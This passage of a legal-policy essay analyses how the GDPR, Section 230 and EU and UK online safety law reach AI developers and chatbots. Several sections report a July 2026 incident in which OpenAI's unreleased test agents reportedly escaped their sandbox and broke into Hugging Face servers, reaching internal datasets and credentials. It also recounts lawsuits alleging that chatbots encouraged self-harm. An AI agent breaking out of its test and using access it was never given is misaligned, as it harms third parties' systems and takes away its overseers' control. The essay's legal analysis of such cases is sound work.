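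The earliest data protection laws were only partly about individual rights. In a 1997 essay that sorted Europe's laws into generations, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger described the first generation as attempts to control the computer itself, largely through permits and registration. That suited a world with a few large machines. Once ordinary businesses had computers, nobody could license every databank, and lawmakers turned to giving people rights over information about themselves. So the framing that lasted was not quite the first one. The earlier framing, in which a powerful machine needs official permission, is closer than anything in the GDPR to what some people now want for the most capable AI models.

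In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty known as Convention 108, which defined personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable individual. The treaty covered companies as well as governments. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive used the same definition and added an economic aim, because differences between national laws were obstructing cross-border business. The GDPR replaced the directive and kept almost the same wording: "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person".

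By then the data protection framing had legal backing that the American plant-pest rule never had. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, makes data protection a right and requires an independent authority to oversee it. Legislators can amend the GDPR by an ordinary vote, but abandoning its basic purpose would require changing the Charter.

### What the authorities can do

A data protection authority can act only on the processing of personal data. "Processing" means almost anything a person or company does with data, from collecting and storing it to deleting it. The "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data, carries most of the duties. A company that handles data on the controller's behalf, such as a cloud host, is a "processor" and has fewer duties.

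A controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. AI developers often rely on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities coordinate, explains how this basis applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, and must need the data to pursue it. Even then, the interests of the people whose data is used may outweigh the developer's.

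Before processing begins, the controller must write an impact assessment if the planned use is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. If it can't reduce the risk, it must consult the authority before going ahead.

Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For AI, their power under Article 58 of the GDPR to ban processing, temporarily or permanently, is more important. A chatbot can't answer its users without processing what they type, and some of that will be personal data, so a ban can take the whole service offline.

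These rules apply whether or not anything is sold or released, whatever the company's size, and without proof that anyone has been harmed. Their main limit is geographical. The GDPR covers organisations with a base in the EU, for activities connected with that base, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

### Credit scores and automated decisions

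Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where the person has explicitly consented, but they come with safeguards such as the right to have a human review the decision. The idea comes from the French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging someone's behaviour on the basis of a computer-generated profile, and barred officials and companies from relying on such a profile alone. It passed into the 1995 directive and then into the GDPR.

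Companies seemed able to avoid Article 22 by having a machine produce a number and a human act on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, relied on this split in a case where a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The agency would explain its method only in outline, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because only the agency could explain the score and it would not have to.

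The Court went further in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. An acceptable explanation could show how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

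Both rulings were conversion by judges, but they stretched the old text in keeping with its existing focus on people assessed by machines. Article 22 does not apply to an AI agent that breaks into a server on its own initiative, because the agent has made no decision about an individual.

### Whether a model contains personal data

Developers who train a language model on pages scraped from the web almost inevitably process personal data. It's less clear whether the finished model holds personal data, because it consists of billions of numerical weights and contains no list of names.

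Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. Developers break text into fragments called tokens, and training adjusts the model's weights to capture how the tokens relate to one another. In Hamburg's view, neither the tokens nor the weights carry information about a particular person. It concluded that storing a model is therefore not processing of personal data, and that unlawful training does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful. Authorities could still police what users enter and what the model produces.

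However, models memorise some of their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. Hamburg knew of such attacks but thought they could take disproportionate effort. The effort matters legally because data counts as personal only if someone could identify the individual by means reasonably likely to be used.

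In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered in December that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people whose data trained it is insignificant, whether through a deliberate attack or ordinary questions. Authorities must judge this case by case, but some models will always fail, such as one tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate that person.

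In the EDPB's view, unlike Hamburg's, authorities may have power over the model itself, even one that a company keeps for internal use. That power depends on how much information about identifiable people the model retains, not on what the model can do. The EDPB also concluded that if a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation as long as that involves no personal data, and the earlier violation should not affect that operation. A developer could therefore take a dangerous model out of data protection law by removing every trace of identifiable people. The law would then apply only to any personal data that users later fed into the model.

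### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Two days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, urged AI companies in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether society should risk "loss of control of our civilization". The companies did not pause, but on 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

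The Garante had acted within ten days of the leak. It cited the leak, the lack of a clear legal basis for training, poor information for users and the absence of age checks. On 11 April it set its conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to tell both users and non-users how it used their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest for training. It had to let people object to the use of their data and have false statements about themselves corrected or erased. It also had to ask users their age, plan a proper age-verification system and run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT came back on 28 April. None of the conditions concerned what the underlying model could do, which was the question in the open letter.

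The investigation continued for another year and a half. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, the first under the GDPR over generative AI according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open enough with users. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close*, it also found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March leak, had lacked age verification and had failed to carry out the earlier media campaign. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

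OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI post a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the entire decision on the first ground, jurisdiction, without examining the others. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a European base answers mainly to the authority of that country. OpenAI had no European base when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act against it. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak. The Irish Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024, more than eight months before the Garante adopted its decision.

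The Garante argued that the one-stop shop did not apply to violations already complete. The judge disagreed, citing a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a case moves with the company until an authority takes a final decision. She thought the Garante's reading would force courts to examine the merits of a case just to decide who could hear it. As PPC Land notes, she also pointed out that other authorities with open investigations had sent their files to Dublin.

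The court published its reasons in May 2026. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and that question now falls to the Irish authority. No appeal by the Garante was publicly known by early December 2026.

The privacy framing explains what the Garante demanded of OpenAI, but the fine did not stand because of rules that divide work among national authorities. Those rules serve the GDPR's other aim, which is to make business across the single market easier. An AI law with a different purpose but the same division of work could have failed in the same way.

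### The case for the GDPR as an AI law

The title of the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the enforcement record on the launch of generative AI as one fine and no survivors. But the essay also contains much of the evidence for the opposing view, that the GDPR is the most usable AI law in Europe.

The Italian block changed ChatGPT within weeks, for users well beyond Italy. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical measures to remove identifying details. In August 2024 the same authority went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts, and X agreed the following month to stop permanently. The Garante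 has also kept DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, off the Italian market.

These results owe a lot to the law's breadth. The GDPR doesn't define AI, so companies can't escape it by building something that falls just outside a definition. It also sets no threshold of computing power that could go out of date. Authorities with staff and investigative powers already exist in every member state, and they can act before a model causes damage.

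Authorities have probably stretched the law furthest over children's use of chatbots. The GDPR contains special protections for children's data, and the Garante has used it to press for age checks on services that might harm children through their replies as much as through the data they record. The Garante is thus using a law about databanks partly to regulate the safety of consumer products. It blocked Replika, a virtual companion chatbot, in February 2023 and fined its maker €5 million in 2025. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the reasons included a late impact assessment and weak safeguards for minors.

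Data protection authorities rarely impose fines. PPC Land cites EDPB figures showing that 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in one. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the court largely upheld the findings of violations. Lack of staff, slow procedure and perhaps lack of will explain this record better than the definition of personal data does.

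The Cross-Border Data Forum essay makes a fair case that informal pressure worked, but the interventions it describes were all about how companies use people's data, inform them or check their age, rather than how companies test or contain their models.

### Privacy professionals move into AI

The GDPR created a profession as well as a set of powers. Public bodies, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale, must appoint a data protection officer and may not dismiss that officer for doing the job. A year after the law took effect, the International Association of Privacy Professionals estimated that about 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered data protection officers. Law firms, consultants, auditors and campaigners also know these rules.

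Many of these people now work on AI. In a 2024 IAPP survey, 69% of the chief privacy officers who responded had taken on responsibility for AI governance, and that year the association began certifying "AI governance professionals". The survey doesn't show what share of AI governance staff came from privacy, and the IAPP has an interest in the trend because it sells the training. Still, the move makes sense, because companies needed someone who could keep an inventory of systems, write impact assessments and answer regulators, and privacy officers already did all three.

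Data protection authorities also took on AI. The French authority created an AI department in January 2023, and the Dutch authority set up a unit to coordinate the oversight of algorithms. When Italy's authority, the Garante, presented its annual report in July 2026, relational AI, deepfakes and AI in schools headed the list of its work, according to Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026).

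Data protection authorities also asked for formal powers under the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board recommended that governments put them in charge of most high-risk AI systems, citing their independence and experience. The Act favours them for some uses by police, border agencies and courts, but for other uses governments often chose other bodies. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked parliament for the role in 2024, but in 2025 Italy gave the main tasks to its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency. Germany's government preferred the regulator for telecoms and energy networks. Expertise in data protection did not automatically bring jurisdiction over AI.

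The expert community may have more influence over which questions people ask. Soon after the Hugging Face incident, a team led by HSF Kramer's head of cyber security and data published *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026). The first legal question in the paper is whether the victim must report a data breach. The paper then covers hacking offences, civil liability and the developer's duties under the AI Act, so the team's training determined where the paper started but did not limit it to data protection.

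### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to change the definition of personal data through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer count as personal data for a company without reasonable means of identifying the person behind it, even if another company could. The proposal would also have confirmed that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data.

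The Commission said it was following a September 2025 Court of Justice ruling on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name and someone else keeps the key. In that case, an EU agency had given the consultancy Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data is not automatically personal for every recipient, since much depends on whether the recipient can identify the people. Critics replied that the Commission had turned a ruling about particular circumstances into a much wider exemption.

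Under the change, a company that held an AI model but could not realistically extract names from it would have had a stronger argument that the GDPR did not apply to the model. That would have moved the law towards Hamburg's position, even if the EDPB disagreed.

IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that the Cypriot presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, deleted the new definition in a February draft. France and Poland welcomed the deletion in comments compiled by the Council of the EU (2026). Germany was less satisfied and offered wording for a relative definition in its own comments (Council of the EU, 2026).

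White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position governments agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, had jointly opposed changing the definition. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". His office and the national authorities have power only where there is personal data, so they had institutional as well as principled reasons to oppose the change.

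The rest of the profession did not side with them. Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* reported that the IAPP thought the package answered long-standing demands from the sector. Privacy officers who work for companies have to apply the rules every day, so they may prefer simpler rules to a wide definition, even if they agree on what the problem is.

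Governments did accept a clause on AI. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems, the campaign group's founder and an opponent of the clause, calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies would automatically have an overriding legitimate interest whenever they used personal data in the context of AI. White describes the same changes as clarifying the legal basis and says safeguards need to be maintained. People would also keep their right to object. If Schrems is right, the Council has kept the law's scope but given up much of its force over AI training, and the unchanged definition matters less than it seems.

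The text is not yet law. Parliament must agree its own position before the two sides can negotiate. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split.

### The Hugging Face incident as a data breach

The GDPR would apply to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face most directly as a personal data breach, which it defines as a security failure that leads, accidentally or unlawfully, to personal data being lost, altered, disclosed or accessed. According to HSF Kramer, it makes no difference that the intruder was an AI agent. The controller must notify its data protection authority without undue delay, where feasible within 72 hours of learning of the breach, and can add details later.

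But the controller in this case is the victim, Hugging Face. It held the data, so it would have had to report, and the authority would have asked whether its security was good enough. Hugging Face is an American company, but it offers its platform to Europeans, so the GDPR plausibly covers its customer records.

The incident may not have been a reportable breach under the GDPR. Hugging Face confirmed in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an intruder had accessed internal datasets and service credentials, and it was still checking whether the intruder had also reached customer data. Dubach later reported that the five customer datasets involved appeared to relate to benchmark material (test problems for AI models), which may contain no information about individuals. Among the credentials, a password tied to a named employee would be personal data, but a key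 that connects two programs usually would not. The legal significance under the GDPR therefore depends on whether the data related to individuals, which has almost nothing to do with why people found the incident alarming.

A prompt notification would not have led an authority to OpenAI either. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found the connection in its logs only on the weekend of 18 July and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, according to Fortune (2026). A 72-hour deadline running from Hugging Face's detection would have expired before anyone could name the developer.

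The five elements of a statutory hook give a mixed result:

| Element | Under the GDPR | In the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Personal data | Any personal data the agents reached; perhaps the model, if it retained personal data from training |
| Whom it binds | Controllers and processors | Hugging Face for the data it held; OpenAI for its training data, but only doubtfully for what its agents took |
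| What event triggers it | Processing; for notification, a breach affecting personal data | Training can count without any release; an escape that touches no personal data does not |
| Which harms count | Risks to people's rights and freedoms | Harm to people in the data, but not damage to Hugging Face's systems or loss of control as such |
| What the authority can order | Fines, corrections, security measures, a ban on processing | Better security for personal data, or an end to unlawful use of it |

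Whether OpenAI is a controller is the least certain entry. A controller decides why and how to process data, but OpenAI did not choose to collect anything from Hugging Face. An authority might still argue that OpenAI chose the test, ran the agents and stored whatever they brought back. No court has ruled on that argument. The geographical limit is another obstacle, because an internal experiment by an American company offers nothing to people in Europe and does not monitor them.

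The GDPR therefore covers the break-in only if the agents accessed personal data. Whether or not they did, the Irish authority could investigate how OpenAI trained the model behind the break-in if that training used Europeans' data, even though OpenAI never meant to release the model. If the training was unlawful, the EDPB's opinion allows for severe remedies, up to an order to erase the model. Because this power depends on how the model was trained, the authority would have had it before the attack too.

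Supporters of the GDPR can reasonably reply that an indirect power is better than none. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. In July, a ban on processing may have been the fastest order available to any European authority against such a developer, and the Irish case against X suggests that the threat of a ban can work within weeks. But the authority would still have to prove a data protection violation, and the company could get the ban lifted by correcting it. OpenAI did much the same in Italy in 2023, satisfying the Garante in four weeks with new notices, a right to object and an age check. A developer could make all of those changes without preventing its agents from breaking out of its tests.

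## Section 230: American internet law and the question of who wrote the content

Unlike the GDPR, which gives authorities power over companies that handle personal data, the most important American internet law of the 1990s gave no authority any new power and protected companies from lawsuits. Under that law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a company's liability depends on who wrote the content in dispute. For two decades, the writer was usually a user. When a chatbot writes something harmful, the writer may be the company itself. The people now suing chatbot makers mostly treat the chatbot as a badly designed product.

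### Prodigy and the 1996 law

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a bulletin board about investing. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. American law held publishers, such as newspapers, liable for whatever they printed, but held distributors, such as bookshops, liable only if they knew or should have known what they were selling. In 1991 a federal court had treated CompuServe, a rival service that did not review posts, as a distributor. Prodigy advertised itself as suitable for families and used content rules, volunteer moderators and software that screened for offensive words. In May 1995 a New York judge held that this control made Prodigy a publisher.

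A service that removed some bad posts therefore risked liability for all the others. Leaving everything up was also risky. The free speech organisation FIRE points out that even CompuServe could have faced liability for any post that someone had complained about. To fix this, two members of Congress, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote the bill that became Section 230.

The main sentence of Section 230, which EFF's *Section 230* (2019) reproduces, forbids courts to treat any provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". In practice, interactive computer services include almost every website and app. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. One company can play both roles. A newspaper's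 website is the content provider for its articles but only the service for its readers' comments. A separate provision protects companies that remove material in good faith. The law does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims.

The courts soon made the protection broader than the text required. After the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisements gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them, and he received many abusive calls, including death threats. He told AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing. Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor that now knew about the posts. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that distributors are a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected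 AOL even after his warnings. It reasoned that liability after notice would push services to delete anything that drew a complaint. Other courts followed, so much of the first framing's strength comes from this one early interpretation. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that Congress may never have meant to protect distributors.

### Twenty years of arguing about authorship

After *Zeran*, people suing a platform for harm first had to show that their complaint was not really about someone else's words. A 13-year-old girl joined MySpace by claiming to be 18, and a man she met through the site later assaulted her. Her family sued MySpace for making no serious effort to check ages. In 2008 an appeals court rejected the claim because it saw it as another way of blaming MySpace for publishing the messages between them. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the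 dating app Grindr, and more than a thousand men came to his home and workplace looking for sex. Herrick argued that Grindr was a defective product because it had no effective way to block an abuser, but he lost in 2019.

Companies lost protection when they helped create illegal content. Roommates.com required people looking for housing to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. In 2008 an appeals court held that the site was partly responsible for creating those profiles, because it had contributed materially to what made them allegedly unlawful.

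Section 230 declared a policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation" and set up no regulator. The FTC could still pursue companies that deceived consumers or collected children's data without permission, but no federal agency gained general authority over how platforms worked. Judges decided whether a company was liable for a harm, and they did not consider whether it could have prevented the harm cheaply.

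### When the service composes the answer

A chatbot generates its replies, so it is hard to name "another" provider who wrote them. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the point in a 2023 hearing about YouTube's recommendations. GZERO Media reports that he suggested AI-generated text goes "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so falls outside the law's protection. Those verbs come from Section 230's definition of the software it covers. The Court resolved the case without interpreting Section 230. Cox and Wyden have said that their law does not protect generative AI.

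The argument for immunity treats a chatbot's answer as an extreme form of search result. Other people wrote the text on which the developer trained the model, and a user wrote the prompt. Courts have also protected automated rearrangement of other people's words. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search result placed his name next to the phrase "indecency with a child", which came from an unrelated case on the same page. He lost in 2016 because Google had not written either piece of text.

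Some arguments for immunity are based on policy. ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) urged Congress to extend the law to AI-generated content, arguing that a wave of lawsuits would otherwise stifle innovation. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who suggests that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. That possibility matters most when a user has deliberately worked around a company's safeguards.

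The case against immunity is stronger for most chatbot conversations. A company loses protection if it is responsible for the content even "in part", and a model that generates every word of its advice contributes more than Roommates.com did with its questionnaire. A chatbot that quotes or closely summarises a web page has a better claim to immunity. Companies seem unsure whether Section 230 protects them. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not relied on it in a suit over a teenager's death, although OpenAI listed it among its defences in a similar suit that November.

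The text of Section 230 has barely changed, but it covers a shrinking share of what people read online as AI models write more of it. This kind of drift usually leaves companies with less legal exposure, but because Section 230 grants immunity, it leaves them more exposed to lawsuits.

### From speech to design

Plaintiffs had meanwhile found a way around the immunity that protected ordinary platforms. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles an hour. One of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which let users put their current speed on a photo. Two of the families sued Snap, saying that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour and that Snap knew of the danger. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

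In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, revived the parents' lawsuit. The parents claimed that Snap had designed a dangerous product, and their complaint did not concern any photo or message. Snap could have fixed the design without reviewing anything its users posted. The text of Section 230 had not changed since Herrick lost to Grindr two years earlier, but plaintiffs had extended product liability law, which developed around cars, machinery and household goods, to the design of apps.

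The distinction is harder to apply to a social media feed. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits over teenage social media addiction, ruled on the features one at a time. She let families sue over weak age checks and poor parental controls, which a company could improve without changing what it published. She held that Section 230 blocked product liability claims over endless feeds and the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, because fixing those would mean publishing less.

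Juries have since been willing to blame design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Meta argued that she was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some force, since an endless feed would addict nobody if the posts were dull, but the judge upheld the verdict. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies had appealed by mid-July.

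On 10 August the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's early appeal in the federal cases. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give companies a right to avoid trial. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, notes that the decision let about 2,400 suits continue without a ruling on whether Section 230 applies to them. Companies must now pay for a full trial before they can appeal on this point, which gives them a strong reason to settle.

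Meta settled with 52 attorneys general on 26 August, days into the trial of a lawsuit brought by four states. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion. About $12 billion is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to check ages, limit teenagers' access at night, cap their daily use and give an independent auditor access to its staff, systems and internal documents.

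The states obtained by agreement measures they might not have won in court. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had put two of them, night-time blocks and default time limits, beyond the reach of product claims in 2023, and the MySpace family had asked for a third, age checks, in 2008. The states also obtained something resembling the supervisor that Congress never created. But the agreement binds only Meta, its auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding, and it sets no precedent. Suits by individuals and school districts continue, though a California appeals court has refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

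Experts on Section 230 still describe these cases in the original terms. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the digital rights group EFF, treats the August decision as a threat to services facing lawsuits over user speech, although the states had brought the case as one about addictive design and deception. Section 230 still protects platforms where the harmful material plainly came from someone else. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while it carried scam apps, though the plaintiffs may try again.

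### Chatbots as defective products

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she sued the company, its founders and Google, which had ties to it. Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025. The judge allowed product claims over defects in the app itself rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict or appeal ruling.

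Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is still pending, they allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. In their product claim, they argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, a standard test for a design defect. In February 2026 a California court coordinated the case with others against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve, and describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm.

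Design is harder to separate from speech in a chatbot than in Snapchat's speed filter. Adam Raine's parents allege that a chatbot's words harmed him. They can point to design choices behind those words, such as how readily the model agrees with users or whether it ends a dangerous conversation, but a jury will see those choices mainly through the words. If higher courts decide that the words are protected speech, the First Amendment could give chatbot companies some of the protection that Section 230 probably does not.

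Other plaintiffs are suing over harm to people who were not talking to the chatbot. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit to proceed over ChatGPT's alleged role in the case of a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI also faces litigation over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

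### Strangers and unreleased models

Product liability can cover people who never bought or used the product. If a car's brakes fail because of a defect, an injured pedestrian can sue the manufacturer. In 1969, California's Supreme Court extended strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, to bystanders. But strict liability applies only to a product that the manufacturer has placed on the market, and the main model behind the Hugging Face incident was an unreleased prototype. The test used in *Raine* depends on what an ordinary customer expects, so it also makes little sense for a model that no customer can use.

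| Element | Design claim by an injured ChatGPT user | The same claim after the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | A product, which some judges accept can include an app or chatbot | A research prototype that was never on sale |
| Whom it binds | The company that designed and supplied it | OpenAI, but as the operator of its own test and not as a supplier |
| What event triggers it | Injury after release | Damage to an outsider during testing |
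| Which harms count | Mainly death, physical injury and, in these suits, psychological harm | Exposed data and credentials, and the cost of repair |
| What a court can order | Damages, and sometimes changes to the design | Probably damages at most |

Hugging Face could try an ordinary negligence claim, which doesn't require a product or a sale. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and was careless in isolating the agents. Courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019, California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a gas leak outside Los Angeles could not recover lost income when the leak had not damaged their property or injured anyone there. Hugging Face might argue that an intrusion into its servers counts as property damage. Section 230 would probably not protect OpenAI, because breaking into a server is not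 publishing someone else's information.

Even a successful claim would come after the damage. If OpenAI's agents had escaped their test without harming anyone, no one would have had grounds to sue for compensation, despite the loss of control. Public nuisance, an older claim for harm to the public at large, also does not require a product.

State governments are pushing further than private plaintiffs. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as deception, meaning that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. The complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, so an internal test can become evidence in a consumer case. But the deception charge still depends on what the company told consumers, so it would be much harder to bring against a developer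 that tested equally dangerous agents but made no public promises. Iowa also brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so its suit is the most likely to show whether consumer law can cover conduct before release.

### Lobbying, free speech and deadlock

Section 230 may have survived more because of technology companies and the First Amendment than because of its framing. The companies certainly mattered. In 2017 their main trade association opposed a bill to remove the immunity for some sex-trafficking claims, then endorsed a revised version that November. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 2 the following March. It remains the only major cut Congress has made to the immunity, and it passed after the industry had changed sides, as Philip Morris did before the 2009 tobacco law.

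The First Amendment explains less of the limit on later rules than Section 230 does. It would protect platforms to some degree without the statute, since the Supreme Court held in 1959 that a state could not punish a bookseller who did not know what was in a book. Brannon and Holmes think this protection is probably narrower than the statute's, according to *Section 230*, their study for Congress. An appeals court upheld the 2018 amendment to Section 230, so Congress can reduce the immunity at least in part. The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to laws that require platforms to carry or remove particular posts.

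Section 230 has also lasted in large part because Congress is deadlocked over how to change it. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes some members who think platforms leave up too much harmful content and others who think they remove too much lawful speech. The two groups want opposite changes to the law. Narrower proposals have failed too, including one from Senator Warner's office that would exempt wrongful-death suits.

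None of these explanations accounts for the position of chatbot companies. OpenAI and Google have at least as much money and political influence as the platforms of 2010, but they face suits over chatbot conversations, and a platform would probably have defeated the same suits if a user had written the words. In 2023, ITIF asked Congress to extend the immunity to AI, and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to exclude generative AI expressly, but Congress did neither. Lobbying and deadlock kept the law in place, but which companies it protects depends in large part on its 1996 distinction between a company's own content and someone else's.

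## Online safety law in the EU and the UK: chatbots treated as search engines and platforms

Like Section 230, European law on online services starts by distinguishing a company's own content from someone else's. But it protects companies less, and since 2022 the EU has added supervision and further duties. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces those duties against the largest services, classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Britain passed a comparable law in 2023. In early 2026 its regulator found that it could investigate a social network for spreading sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, but could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app.

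### From hosting to systemic risk

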